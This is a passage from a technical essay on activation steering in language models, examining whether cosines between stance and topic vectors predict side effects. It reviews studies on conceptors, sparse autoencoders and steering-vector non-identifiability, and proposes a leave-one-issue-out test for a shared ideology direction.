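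$$\alpha\,\gamma_Z^\top\,\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\gamma_W=\alpha\,\langle\gamma_Z,\gamma_W\rangle_C,$$

which is zero if the two concepts are orthogonal under the causal inner product.

Park, Choe and Veitch tested this in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 with 27 concepts, including verb forms, plurals, capital letters and pairs of languages. The directions for most pairs of concepts were nearly orthogonal. They also steered the model on 15 prompts that called for the word "king", such as "Long live the". Adding the male–female vector made "queen" more likely relative to "king" but left the likelihood of "King" relative to "king" about the same. With the strongest steering on "Long live the", "queen" became the most likely next word and "king" dropped out of the top five.

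Most separable concepts in LLaMA-2 were also orthogonal under the ordinary dot product, which the researchers had not expected. The main exception was a concept for common versus rare words, which overlapped with many others under the ordinary dot product but not under the causal product. In Gemma-2B, the causal product reflected meaning but the ordinary dot product did not.

*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, by Park et al., extended the framework to more than 900 concepts in Gemma and LLaMA-3. A LessWrong forum post, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, disputes both papers' conclusions, arguing that the orthogonality appears practically everywhere, including where it shouldn't. Yao et al. cite a similar argument by Golechha et al. that near-orthogonality is common in high dimensions and that whitening can itself induce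 it.

Near-zero values for separable concepts are therefore weak evidence unless inseparable concepts give clearly larger ones. In LLaMA-2, some inseparable concepts did give larger values. The verb-form concepts overlapped with one another, and English–French overlapped with French–German and French–Spanish.

But these concepts also share words. If one concept subtracts "accept" from "accepts" and another subtracts it from "accepted", the shared term alone would give a cosine of about 0.5 even if the three vectors were unrelated. English–French and German–Spanish, which have no language in common, were nearly orthogonal. A stricter test would use concepts that can't vary freely and have no words in common. The steering results are better evidence for the framework, because we would not expect an arbitrary direction to raise "queen" over "king".

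Only some pairs of political concepts satisfy the condition of free variation. Ideology and the choice between two political topics are separable in principle, since a text can be left or right on either the minimum wage or abortion. A stance on the minimum wage is not separable from the topic of the minimum wage, because a text has to address the topic to take a stance on it. The theory therefore doesn't predict a right angle for that pair. Nor does it predict one between Bornfree's anarchist–reformist direction and a direction for politics as a whole, since a text that isn't about politics is normally neither anarchist nor reformist.

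The formula also applies only to the model's last step. Park, Choe and Veitch say they do not address the activations of intermediate layers, where Tam and Outcry steer. A researcher could replace the vocabulary's covariance with that of activations from real text, but would then be assuming that separable concepts are uncorrelated in that text. Park, Choe and Veitch warn that such concepts may well be correlated in natural text, and party and subject are likely to be correlated in congressional tweets.

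### Large entries and the choice of layer

A few very large entries can determine the cosine between two vectors, even when the vectors have thousands of entries. For example, if the stance and topic vectors are orthogonal and each has length 10, their cosine is 0. Adding one more entry of 10 to both makes their dot product 100 and each squared length 200, so the cosine rises to 0.5.

Large entries can also hide an overlap. Suppose a stance vector and a topic vector each have length 10, and their cosine is 0.5. If only the stance vector gains an extra entry of 30, the dot product stays at 50, but the stance vector's length rises to 31.6 and the cosine falls to 0.16.

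Taking a difference of means cancels any entry that is equally large in all activations. But large entries that also vary with something incidental, such as punctuation, can distort the cosine. A simple check is to recompute the cosine without the ten entries that contribute most to the vectors' lengths. Another is to divide every entry by its standard deviation before computing the cosine, which is equivalent to whitening that ignores correlations between entries.

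The angle can also change from layer to layer, because each layer adds its output to the residual stream. Suppose that for each unit of stance, the next layer adds half a unit along the topic direction. The stance vector $(0,1)$ becomes $(0.5,1)$, and its cosine with the topic direction $(1,0)$ rises from 0 to 0.45. Steering along the stance direction then also moves the activation along the topic direction one layer later, even though the two directions were orthogonal where the researcher measured them.

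Researchers often estimate a direction at one layer and use it unchanged at another because the activations have the same number of entries. Yao and colleagues object that this needs an explicit map between the layers. They also note that residual-stream activations grow longer over the layers, so a vector of fixed length is a smaller share of the activation at later layers. For steering at layer 18, the relevant cosines are therefore the one at layer 18 and, for the shifted activations, those at later layers. Picking the smallest cosine among 32 layers would exaggerate the case for separation.

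### When a concept takes several directions

A single topic direction may leave out much of what a model represents about a topic. Suppose a model represents text about the minimum wage with two directions, $(1,0,0)$ for workers' incomes and $(0,1,0)$ for the number of jobs. A typical text mentions both, so the topic direction from difference of means is $(1,1,0)$. If supporters of an increase write more about incomes and opponents more about jobs, the stance direction is $(1,-1,0)$. The cosine between topic and stance is 0, yet the stance direction lies in the plane spanned by the incomes and jobs directions. Steering along it would change which part of the subject the reply discusses.

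The remedy is to compare subspaces, which are sets of directions together with all their combinations. To compare two of them, first find the direction in one and the direction in the other with the smallest possible angle between them. Then repeat the search among directions at right angles to those already chosen, until no directions are left. The resulting angles are called principal angles. If each subspace has $k$ dimensions, subspace overlap is the mean of their squared cosines:

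$$\text{overlap}=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\cos^2\theta_i.$$

It is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 if every direction in one is orthogonal to every direction in the other.

A floor and a wall meet at a right angle but share a line, so their principal angles are 0 and 90 degrees and their overlap is 0.5. Two planes in four dimensions whose principal angles are both 45 degrees also have an overlap of 0.5, but they share no line. Because different arrangements can have the same overlap, a researcher should also report the separate angles.

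### Overlap between political subspaces

Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Conceptors for Semantic Steering*, measured overlap for political leaning, sentiment and depression in the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-3B. For each concept, they used 100 contrast pairs, such as a left-leaning and a right-leaning sentence, and stored an activation for each of the 200 sentences.

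The political subspace was built by pooling both sides of each concept instead of subtracting one from the other. It therefore contains what left-leaning and right-leaning sentences have in common, including that they are political, as well as what separates them.

With ten directions per concept, political leaning had an overlap of about 0.19 with sentiment and 0.20 with depression, while the overlap between sentiment and depression was 0.34. The ordering was the same in all three models. For two narrower subjects, abortion and LGBTQ rights, the overlap at layer 15 of Gemma-2-2B was about 0.50.

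The figures 0.19 and 0.50 don't come from the same comparison, so the large gap between them may be misleading. For layer 15 of Gemma-2-2B, the paper's appendix gives an overlap of 0.28 for politics and sentiment and 0.53 for the two social issues, which is a little less than twice as large. The appendix and the main text also differ slightly on the social issues at this layer, and the paper doesn't explain why.

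Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues call politics and sentiment near-orthogonal, but the overlap between the two subspaces is 0.19. Two random ten-dimensional subspaces in a space of 2,000 dimensions would have an expected overlap of $10/2000$, or 0.005, which is nearly 40 times smaller. If the 0.19 were spread evenly across the ten principal angles, each would have a cosine of 0.44.

Much of this overlap could come from a component common to all text, because the calculation doesn't subtract the mean from the activations. The ten directions are those along which the raw activations are largest. When activations share a large common part, the first of these directions mostly reflects that part, whatever the sentences are about. The paper reports that Qwen's activations collapse into very few components, as one would expect if a common part dominated.

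If one of the ten directions is fully shared, it contributes 0.1 to the overlap. Removing it would leave an overlap of $(1.9-1)/9$, or 0.10, across the other nine directions for politics and sentiment, and $(5-1)/9$, or 0.44, for abortion and LGBTQ rights. These calculations are illustrative, not results from the study. They suggest that a common component could account for about half of the overlap between politics and sentiment, but much less of the overlap between abortion and LGBTQ rights.

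Even the remaining overlap of 0.44 may not reflect a shared ideology. Sentences on abortion and LGBTQ rights also share the vocabulary of rights and law, an argumentative style, and perhaps a sentence format. For comparison, the two sides of a single concept overlapped by about 0.50 to 0.67 in the paper, so 0.44 is just below that range.

To find out how much of the overlap comes from shared political wording, a researcher could subtract the mean activation and repeat the calculation with sentences on two unrelated political subjects, such as road building and fishing quotas. If those also overlapped by about 0.4, political wording would explain most of the result. The researcher could also subtract each topic's average, leaving only the differences between left and right. A large overlap between those differences on abortion and on LGBTQ rights would be much better evidence of a common ideology.

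The study's other measure of size is also hard to interpret politically. At the setting the study used, the political subspace in Gemma-2-2B had the equivalent of 197.3 directions out of a possible 200. With 200 sentences, almost any variation among them counted as part of the concept. The figures for sentiment (196.4) and depression (197.8) were nearly the same.

### Steering with a conceptor

The study steers by multiplying the activation by a matrix called a conceptor, not by adding a vector. If $R$ is the average of $xx^\top$ over the sentences' activations $x$, the conceptor is

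$$C=R\,(R+\alpha^{-2}I)^{-1}.$$

It keeps a share $\sigma/(\sigma+\alpha^{-2})$ of the activation along each main direction of $R$, where $\sigma$ is the average squared size of the sentences' activations along that direction. At $\alpha=10$, it keeps 99% of the activation along a direction with $\sigma=1$ and half along one with $\sigma=0.01$. The program then either replaces the activation with a multiple of the result or mixes the two.

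Conceptors can also be combined using operations such as AND and AND-NOT. AND keeps the directions that both conceptors support. AND-NOT keeps the directions of one concept and suppresses those of the other, in a direct attempt to isolate the first.

To test the combinations, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues wrote 300 multiple-choice questions for each pair of concepts and gave them to Gemma-2-2B. One option matched both concepts, two each matched only one concept, and one was neutral. They read the model's answer from the probabilities of the four answer letters.

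| Combination, and option | Average probability without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment but not politics: sentiment-only option | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Sentiment but not politics: neutral option | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Abortion but not LGBTQ rights: abortion-only option | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Abortion but not LGBTQ rights: LGBTQ-only option | 0.31 | 0.22 |

When the model was steered toward sentiment without politics, the probability of the politics-only option barely changed. Most of the sentiment-only option's gain came from neutral answers, so the model became less neutral without becoming less political. The abortion test was a clearer success, because the probability of the wanted subject rose while that of the unwanted one fell. The model chose the abortion-only option on 30% of questions, up from 19%. The two subjects in this test had an overlap of 0.5, larger than the overlap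 between sentiment and politics, and this did not prevent selective steering.

These questions mostly ask the model to choose between subjects, such as which should be the government's top priority, so they don't test whether the stance on abortion can change while the subject stays the same. The figures are also for each method's best configuration, and in the study's main search conceptors had 63 combinations of strength settings for each arrangement, compared with 4 for the methods that add a vector.

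Political steering had a small effect on open-ended writing. On 500 new prompts, a classifier gave the steered reply a higher political score than the unsteered one 53% of the time in Gemma-2-2B and 60% in Gemma-2-9B. With 500 prompts, chance alone could easily produce 53%. Sentiment steering did better, at 68% and 72%.

The comparison method, DiffMean, scored 50% and 48% on politics. The study built its vector by averaging both sides together and subtracting unrelated sentences, which makes it a topic vector rather than the usual stance vector, which runs from one side to the other. Its weak effect on political slant is therefore little evidence about stance vectors. Of the conceptor configurations that mixed the old and new activations, 13% produced degenerate text, compared with 30% for DiffMean. Replacing the activation outright raised the conceptor figure to 38%.

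The most relevant result for political steering comes from 300 questions, each with a left-leaning option, a right-leaning option and two neutral ones. Without steering, Gemma-2-2B chose the left option on 70% of questions, the right on about 22% and a neutral one on about 8%. With the political conceptor, it chose the left on 84% and a neutral one on none, leaving 16% for the right.

The left gained 14 percentage points, and more than half of that gain matches the disappearance of neutral answers. Among answers that took a side, the left's share still rose from 76% to 84%. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues interpret this to mean that the model's existing lean grew stronger and that it hedged less.

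They then told the model that it was a Republican and repeated the test. Steering raised the left option from 50.3% to 54.0% and the right option from 44.0% to 46.0%, while neutral answers again fell to zero. Among answers that took a side, the left's share barely changed, from 53.3% to 54.0%. In this version of the test, the conceptor made the model take a side more often but had almost no effect on which side it took.

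## Whether the angle predicts what steering does

In the conceptor experiment, abortion and LGBTQ rights overlapped more than politics and sentiment did, yet steering still distinguished the two social issues. So a large overlap doesn't always prevent steering from separating two concepts, and steering might also fail to separate them when the overlap is small. Experiments on other subjects have tested this more directly. In some, steering with features that looked separate changed several properties of the text at once. But in others, larger cosines were associated with larger side effects or more mistakes.

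### Features that look separate but change several things

In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment closest to the problem of stance and topic. They wrote a grammar that generates sentences with four properties: voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is active, present, positive and about science. Domain is close to topic, but sentiment is a rougher stand-in for stance, since a sentence can be gloomy without taking a side. Because the grammar sets every label, the researchers knew each sentence's properties and could choose how often any two occurred together.

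Mueller and colleagues trained several kinds of sparse autoencoder, the type of network that Tam used, on activations from two small models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. They found that most features helped to predict only one property. Each property was spread over many features, and a probe generally needed about ten of them before its accuracy levelled off. From this, they expected that steering with a feature might fail to change the property it predicted, but would rarely change the others.

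To test this, they took the feature that correlated best with each value, such as positive sentiment, and set it to five times its highest activation in the training data. A classifier on the model's last layer measured how far the log-odds of every value moved. If $\Delta_i$ is the change for the intended value, its selectivity is

$$\text{selectivity}_i=\frac{|\Delta_i|}{\sum_j|\Delta_j|},$$

where $j$ runs over the values of the other three properties. The score has no upper limit. It equals 1 when the intended change is as large as all the unintended changes together. The table gives the mean score for three kinds of autoencoder, with a weak (0.1) or strong (0.9) correlation between two of the values in the training sentences, for example positive sentiment and science.

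| Autoencoder | Pythia-70M, weak | Pythia-70M, strong | Gemma-2-2B, weak | Gemma-2-2B, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Top-K | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Sparse shift | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.36 |

At a score of 0.84, the unintended changes add up to about 1.2 times the intended one, and at 0.25 they add up to four times as much. These totals make the side effects look larger than they are, because a feature for positive sentiment is scored against the summed changes in eight other values (two for voice, two for tense and four for domain). At 0.25, each of these moves half as far as sentiment on average. The formula also counts some changes twice, since a shift from present to past raises one value and lowers the other. A feature that changed sentiment and tense equally and nothing else would score only 0.5.

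Even so, these are large side effects for features that had looked specific. The best single feature scored above 1 in only two of the twelve conditions. A strong correlation in the training sentences didn't consistently lower the score. With the Top-K autoencoder, the score was lower under strong correlation in Pythia (0.53 against 0.84) but higher in Gemma (0.67 against 0.45).

Mueller and colleagues' choice of features may be part of the problem. They cite earlier work that found hardly any overlap between the features that detect a concept in the input and those that control it in the output. They also steered very strongly, used artificial sentences, and measured the results at the last layer rather than in generated text. They judged separation by what each feature predicted, without comparing the angles between features. Their result therefore counts most directly against inferring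 that two concepts can be controlled separately because they can be detected separately. A researcher makes this inference when they find that a stance probe ignores topic and conclude that steering stance will leave topic unchanged.

### Effects that add up without staying apart

In the same experiment, Mueller and colleagues tested whether features interact by steering with two at once and comparing the result with the sum of their separate effects. Across features for science and positive sentiment, the sum predicted the combined effect almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ (the share of variation the prediction accounts for) between 0.98 and 1.00.

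Effects can be this close to additive even when the features are poorly selective, meaning that each also changes the attribute the other is meant to control. For example, the sentiment feature might raise the log-odds of positive sentiment by 2 and of science by 1, while the science feature raises science by 3 and positive sentiment by 0.5. Steering with both then raises positive sentiment by 2.5 and science by 4, which are the sums of the separate effects, but the sentiment feature moves the domain half as far as it moves sentiment. Effects add in this way in any linear computation, whatever the angles between its inputs.

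The $R^2$ is also a lenient measure here. Because the steering strengths ranged from 0.1 to 5, large main effects dominate the comparison and could hide a modest interaction. Finding that a stance vector and a topic vector have additive effects would show that their joint effect is predictable, but the stance vector could still change the topic every time.

*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* measured how steering each of 67 behaviours affected the others in three open-weight models. Side effects were common and often asymmetric, so steering behaviour A could change behaviour B a lot while steering B hardly changed A. The cosine between two vectors is the same in either order, so it can't explain the asymmetry.

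Side effects can be asymmetric when later layers read behaviours along directions that differ from the steering vectors. Suppose the steering vectors for A and B are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, which are orthogonal, but later layers read A along $(1,0)$ and B along $(1,1)$. Adding the vector for A raises the reading of B by 1, but adding the vector for B leaves the reading of A unchanged. The existing similarity measures in the paper did not account for the pattern of side effects, and the paper's own forecasts did better. The paper found that the size of a side effect depended mainly on the target behaviour, and that the model's unsteered activations helped to predict the side effect's direction.

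### Hundreds of orthogonal vectors for one behaviour

Two vectors can be at right angles to each other and still have the same effect. In 2024, a researcher working with Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, a small model now several generations old, found more than 800 mutually orthogonal vectors that each made it answer in code.

The search began with a vector of length 7 that produced Python code when the researcher added it at layer 8. An optimiser then adjusted a new vector until it led to nearly the same average activations at layer 16 as the original. After every step, the program removed the new vector's components along the original and all the vectors already found, to keep them all orthogonal. Activations in this model have 2,048 entries, so at most 2,048 such vectors can exist. The search returned 1,558 before the new ones shrank towards zero. The vectors began to produce code less reliably in the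 high 800s, and after about the 1,000th, most replies contained no code.

The new vectors had lengths of around 20, much longer than the original's 7. The ones that the researcher shortened to 7 stopped producing code. A single "code" direction could explain this. If $k$ mutually orthogonal vectors each have a cosine of $c$ with some direction, then $kc^2$ cannot exceed 1. With 800 vectors, $c$ can be as large as 0.035. A vector of length 20 would then push the activation $20\times0.035$, or 0.7 units, along the code direction. The original could push it equally far with a cosine of only 0.1. If so, the vectors share a small component that makes the model produce code, and their other components make them orthogonal overall.

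If a single shared direction produces the code, the average of 20 such vectors should produce code too, because averaging preserves their component along that direction and shrinks the unrelated parts. The average did not produce code, but averages did once they were multiplied by the square root of the number of vectors, which restored their length. The single-direction account is therefore incomplete at best, and length seems to matter in a way that a simple linear effect would not predict.

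Other explanations are that the model stores common concepts several times over, or that each vector promotes one of many tokens associated with code, after which the model continues in the same style. The vectors might also be artificial inputs unlike anything the model meets in normal use. Their length suggests this, although they also worked on prompts outside the search. The experiment doesn't decide between these explanations, and it gives little evidence of how often orthogonal vectors have the same effect in practice, because the optimiser was set up to find such cases. But it does show that orthogonal vectors don't always have different effects, so a stance vector could be orthogonal to a topic vector and still push the text towards that topic.

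The computation in later layers makes this less mysterious. When someone adds a small vector $v$ at one layer, the activation at a later layer changes by approximately $Jv$, where the matrix $J$ records how sensitive each later entry is to each earlier one. For example, let

$$J=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&0.1\end{pmatrix}.$$

A map that turns $(1,0)$ into $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ into $(1,0.1)$ takes orthogonal inputs to outputs with a cosine of 0.995. In a related experiment, two orthogonal steering vectors with similar effects on the output changed a later layer's activations in directions with a cosine of 0.52. The average across all pairs of vectors tested was 0.25.

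Two vectors $a$ and $b$ remain orthogonal after this step only if $a^\top J^\top Jb=0$. This is a weighted dot product like the one used in whitening, but with weights that come from the later layers. Since $J$ depends on both the model and the activation, the same two vectors can stay orthogonal on one prompt but not on another.

### Can behaviour identify the vector?

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) generalize this in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*. Let $J$ now be the matrix from a change in activation to a change in the model's scores for the next token. If some vector $v_0$ satisfies $Jv_0=0$, then adding $v+v_0$ has the same effect as adding $v$, to a first approximation. The same is true for any multiple of $v_0$. A researcher therefore cannot determine from the model's output alone which of these vectors is "the" steering vector.

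If they are right, the angle between stance and topic is partly arbitrary. Suppose that activations have two entries and the output depends only on the first. Then adding the topic vector $(1,1)$ has the same effect on the output as adding either of the stance vectors $(1,0)$ and $(1,-1)$. But $(1,0)$ is at 45 degrees to the topic vector, while $(1,-1)$ is orthogonal to it.

It is harder to establish how much freedom a real model allows. A vocabulary has more tokens than an activation has entries, so $J$ need not ignore any direction completely. Venkatesh and Kurapath rely on the idea that many directions have very little effect, and they estimate how many from the variation in activations over 200 prompts. They found appreciable variation in 57 to 63 of 4,096 directions in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and in 116 to 139 of 2,048 in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct.

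These counts don't support the conclusion. If each prompt supplies one activation, the activations from 200 prompts can vary along at most 199 directions, so this method would class over 90% of the directions in either model as inactive, regardless of how later layers used them. Later layers may also respond strongly to a direction along which activations rarely vary. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not check their estimate against $J$ itself.

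Their main experiment adds a random orthogonal vector $v_\perp$ to $v$ and tests whether the text changes. They made vectors for formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness, and scored the text with ready-made classifiers. They measured the change with Cohen's $d$, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores. The average $d$ between text steered with $v$ and text steered with $v+v_\perp$ was 0.12 in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, both below 0.2, the usual limit for a negligible effect.

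But $v_\perp$ had a length of only 1. If $v$ has length 10, its cosine with $v+v_\perp$ is 0.995, so the experiment compares two nearly identical vectors. The angle changes substantially only if $v$ also has a length of about 1. A random vector that short may do little to the text whatever its direction, in which case the small $d$ is not evidence that its direction has no effect.

The vector $v$ itself may also have had little effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath write that steering reliably shifted the text, and they plot scores against strength, but they give no effect size for steered against unsteered text. This omission matters when they compare $v$ with a second vector for each trait, extracted with principal component analysis, which finds the direction of greatest variation. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors had a cosine of −0.54, but $d$ was only 0.19. Two vectors that point in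 largely opposite directions might have the same effect through the ignored directions. A simpler explanation is that neither vector changed the sentiment much.

An appendix has a better test, in which $v_\perp$ is as long as $v$. There the orthogonal vector clearly changed the model's scores for the next token. In Qwen, adding $v_\perp$ on top of $v$ moved these scores 85% to 105% as far as adding $v$ alone had. In Llama, the range was 54% to 84%.

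The conclusion in the appendix differs because it is based on comparing this movement with the distance between text steered by $v$ and text steered by an unrelated random vector. The movement was only 0.47 to 0.73 times that distance. The ratio is low largely because of how the comparison is designed, since replacing $v$ with a random vector removes one effect and adds another. For formality in Llama, $v$ moved the scores by 119 and $v_\perp$ by 64. If the two effects are unrelated, the Pythagorean theorem gives a distance of $\sqrt{119^2+64^2}$, or 135, for the replacement, which is close to the reported 137. The orthogonal vector therefore behaved much like any other random vector of its length.

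Venkatesh and Kurapath suggest that a random vector changes many word choices without pushing a trait such as formality in any consistent direction, and their figures fit that reading. But finding that two vectors produce equally formal text is much weaker than finding that they produce the same text. A researcher who scored only the stance of steered replies could likewise find two vectors equivalent when one of them had changed what the replies were about. The mathematical argument holds for any direction that later layers ignore, but the experiments mostly fail to show how many such directions there are.

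### Where the cosine did track the outcome

Several studies have found that the cosine between two vectors helps predict the effects of steering. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* comes closest to testing side effects directly. This 2025 paper placed 301 words on 28 semantic scales, using the vectors that represent words before the first layer of three Gemma 3 models. Moving a word along one scale also changed how the model judged it on others. This side effect grew roughly linearly with the cosine between the two scales' vectors. In the smallest model, it averaged 10 percentage points for the most closely aligned pairs. The two larger models, with 12 and 27 billion parameters, showed the same pattern with smaller effects.

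Kuli found a similar link among emotions in the speech model Moshi. The directions for anger, happiness and surprise were almost as close to one another as to repeat measurements of themselves, after Kuli separated the speakers. The direction for sadness stood well apart. When Kuli steered 720 emotionally neutral sentences towards each emotion, a classifier gave these average probabilities:

| Steered towards | Intended emotion | Strongest rival |
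|---|---|---|
| Sadness | 0.650 | 0.037 (happiness) |
| Happiness | 0.481 | 0.276 (surprise) |
| Anger | 0.177 | 0.328 (happiness) |
| Surprise | 0.136 | 0.463 (happiness) |

Random vectors of the same length barely changed the emotion, so the drift towards happiness came from the directions themselves. The geometry correctly suggested that three of the emotions would be hard to steer separately, but not that all three would sound happy. The happy direction also worked fairly well, even though it had the smallest lead over its nearest neighbour. Kuli gives no correlation coefficient, and one would mean little with only four emotions in one model.

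Moshi also produces some emotions poorly. When it merely re-rendered real angry recordings, they kept only 40% of their anger score, so the direction can't fully explain anger's poor result.

Kuli then tried to improve control by reducing the overlap. The vectors for the three similar emotions share a direction, and removing half of each vector's component along it raised the anger score from 0.184 to 0.288 and halved the happiness that came with it, but lowered the surprise score from 0.139 to 0.044. Removing the entire shared component changed the cosine between anger and happiness from 0.69 to −0.56, but the anger score fell to 0.016. Much of the steering effect evidently came from the shared component. Removing the topic from a stance vector could likewise weaken steering if the model partly expresses the stance through the topic.

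Zeng and colleagues tested whether vectors from text could steer images and whether vectors from images could steer text. They scored each transferred vector by how much of the native vector's effect it recovered. Across 63 combinations of concept, model and range of layers, recovery had a rank correlation of 0.38 with the cosine between the text and image vectors. The ordinary correlation was 0.22, so a straight line would account for about 5% of the variation in recovery. In one model, UniAR, the rank correlation reached 0.76 for text vectors applied to images.

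Two concepts, size and near against far, were exceptions to the trend. In UniAR, the text and image vectors for each concept had cosines around zero. Yet in all three models, the text vector recovered more than 80% of the image vector's effect over some range of layers. Zeng and colleagues made these vectors from ordinary contrast pairs, whereas the researcher had optimised the vectors for code to be orthogonal and equivalent. The comparison is somewhat loose, because the text vector may have worked best at layers other than those with the near-zero cosine, and each vector had its own range of strengths.

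Cosines predicted steering much more accurately in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), which compared directions for the same concept. The paper considers 14 directions with a trained probe at one end, and asks how strongly each one steers compared with the difference of means. To keep the comparison fair, it adds each direction at the strength that causes a fixed amount of side effects. Its prediction is

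$$\frac{\text{effect of }w}{\text{effect of the difference of means}}\approx\frac{\text{strength allowed for }w}{\text{strength allowed for the difference of means}}\times\cos,$$

where the cosine is between $w$ and the difference of means. The probe's cosine was 0.25 to 0.46 and it could push only 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard, so the formula puts its effect at no more than about 0.7 of the other's. Over the 14 directions, predicted and measured effects had correlations of 0.91 to 1.00 in all six cases.

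A correlation this high shows that the curve has the right shape, but neighbouring directions on a curve tend to have similar effects anyway. The predicted values were too low in Gemma, where the difference of means contains a large component that has no effect on behaviour. For example, suppose the difference of means is $(3,4)$ and only the first entry affects behaviour. A vector along $(1,0)$ has a cosine of 0.6 with it, which at equal strength predicts 60% of its effect. In fact the vector along $(1,0)$ steers better, because all of its length is in the entry that affects behaviour. An inert component in a topic vector would likewise lower its cosine with a stance vector, making their overlap look smaller than it is.

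Among tests between different concepts, the largest correlation comes from a study that didn't steer its models. In *Adversarial Concept Search*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the angle between two concepts predicts errors when a model has to combine them. Some tests used two-step questions, such as when the author of *1984* was born. The researchers kept only cases where the model could answer both steps separately. They took an activation for each step, subtracted the average activation for similar prompts, and used the absolute cosine between the two results as a measure of interference.

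In Llama-3.2-3B, accuracy fell as interference rose, with a correlation of −0.855. Lu and colleagues found similarly strong relationships in two larger models, OLMo-7B and Qwen2.5-14B. In a second task, where models answered factual questions in other languages, interference between the fact and the language also helped predict errors. Chinese in Qwen2.5-14B was the one exception, perhaps because that model learned many facts directly in Chinese.

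The correlation of −0.855 is across groups of questions with similar interference, and grouping removes most of the scatter. If accuracy fell evenly from 60% to 40% across ten equal groups, the correlation would be −1 between groups but only about −0.13 across individual questions. So the cosine can identify a harder set of questions but is a weak predictor of the result on any one of them.

Lu and colleagues attribute the relationship to noise. A perfect readout can recover two features exactly even when their vectors overlap, as Garg and colleagues showed with "cat" and "happy". But the more the vectors overlap, the more a small error in the activation disturbs the recovery. If the same holds for politics, the overlap between the vectors for a side and a topic would predict how well a model can combine the two when asked. Whether adding a stance vector also changes the topic is a separate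 question, although interference could affect both.

### A warning, but no guarantee

These results fit together if the topic direction is an imperfect guide to how later layers read the topic. Call the stance vector $v$, the topic direction $t$ and the vector that a later layer uses to read the topic $w$. Let $a$ be the cosine between $v$ and $t$, and $b$ the cosine between $w$ and $t$. The cosine between $v$ and $w$, which decides the effect, must then lie between

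$$ab-\sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}\quad\text{and}\quad ab+\sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}.$$

| Stance vector with topic direction ($a$) | Reader with topic direction ($b$) | Possible cosines between stance vector and reader |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | −0.87 to 0.87 |
| 0 | 0.8 | −0.60 to 0.60 |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | −0.33 to 0.81 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.28 to 1.00 |

Even when stance and topic are at right angles, the reading can change a lot in either direction. The range excludes zero only in the last row, where the reading is certain to change. Excluding zero requires $a^2+b^2$ to be greater than 1. If the stance vector has a cosine of 0.3 with the topic direction, the reader's cosine with that direction would have to exceed 0.95.

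Most vectors will fall between the ends of these ranges. In a space with thousands of dimensions, the parts of $v$ and $w$ orthogonal to $t$ will usually be nearly orthogonal to each other, unless something links them. The cosine between $v$ and $w$ will then be close to $ab$, so across many vectors the side effect tends to grow with $a$, as the word scales show. But training can link any particular pair, such as anarchism and the state, whatever the angle between their directions.

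The cosine is therefore most useful as a warning when it is large after correction for noise and shared material, and when adding the topic vector changes the topic much more than adding a random vector of equal length. The second condition suggests that $b$ is not small. If a minimum-wage stance vector had a cosine of 0.5 with the topic direction for immigration, a researcher would have good reason to expect immigration to appear in the steered replies, and to rebuild the vector before using it. A cosine of 0.02 would remove that reason for concern, but the researcher would still need to check the replies' topics.

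## Whether one ideology direction serves every issue

A stance vector can work on only one topic even if it doesn't change the topic of a reply. If a model represents ideology independently of topic, a direction learned from texts about taxes should also change the model's stance on abortion. A vector that changes only the stance on taxes represents a position on taxes rather than a general ideology, even if its cosine with the tax topic direction is close to zero.

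### Holding out one issue

A vector can move a model's stance on many issues even if the issues don't share a direction. Suppose a model represents the left–right difference on nine issues with nine perpendicular vectors of length 1. Their sum has length 3 and a cosine of 1/3 with each of them. A researcher who extracts one vector from texts on all nine issues would get this sum. It would move the model's stance on all nine, but not on a tenth issue with its own perpendicular vector. Kim and colleagues' direction, which moved essays on nine issues, could in principle be such a sum, because they made it from the names of lawmakers who have positions on all nine.

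A leave-one-issue-out test can tell a bundle from a shared direction:

1. Choose nine issues and collect matched left-wing and right-wing texts on each.
2. Set one issue aside, say abortion. Compute the difference of means within each of the other eight, scale each difference to length 1, and average them.
3. Steer the model on abortion with this vector and measure how far its stance moves.
4. Do the same with a vector made from the abortion texts and with random vectors, all of the same length.
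5. Repeat with each of the other issues set aside in turn.

The result to report is transfer, the effect of the eight-issue vector as a share of the effect of the issue's own vector. If the abortion vector moves replies on abortion by 2 points on a seven-point scale and the eight-issue vector moves them by 1.4, transfer is 70%. If the eight-issue vector merely combined unrelated vectors, its transfer would be about as low as a random vector's.

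The American left supports a higher minimum wage and stricter gun laws, so if each pair of texts argues for and against a proposal, the left-wing text may usually be the one in favour. The vector could then transfer to a new issue by making the model agree with proposals in general. To prevent this, about half of the proposals should be ones the left opposes, such as a ban on abortion or a cut in income tax.

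### Comparing directions issue by issue

The matching geometric check is to extract a direction for each issue separately and compute the cosine between every two. Under the additive model, the direction for issue $k$ is

$$d_k=g+u_k,$$

where $g$ is the difference between the sides that all issues have in common, and $u_k$ is what the mixed part, which depends on topic and stance together, adds on issue $k$. If the $u_k$ are equally long and unrelated to $g$ and to each other, the cosine between any two issues is

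$$c=\frac{\|g\|^2}{\|g\|^2+\|u\|^2},$$

the common part's share of the squared length. Averaging over $n$ other issues shrinks their specific parts, so the averaged vector has a higher cosine with the held-out direction, namely $c/\sqrt{c+(1-c)/n}$.
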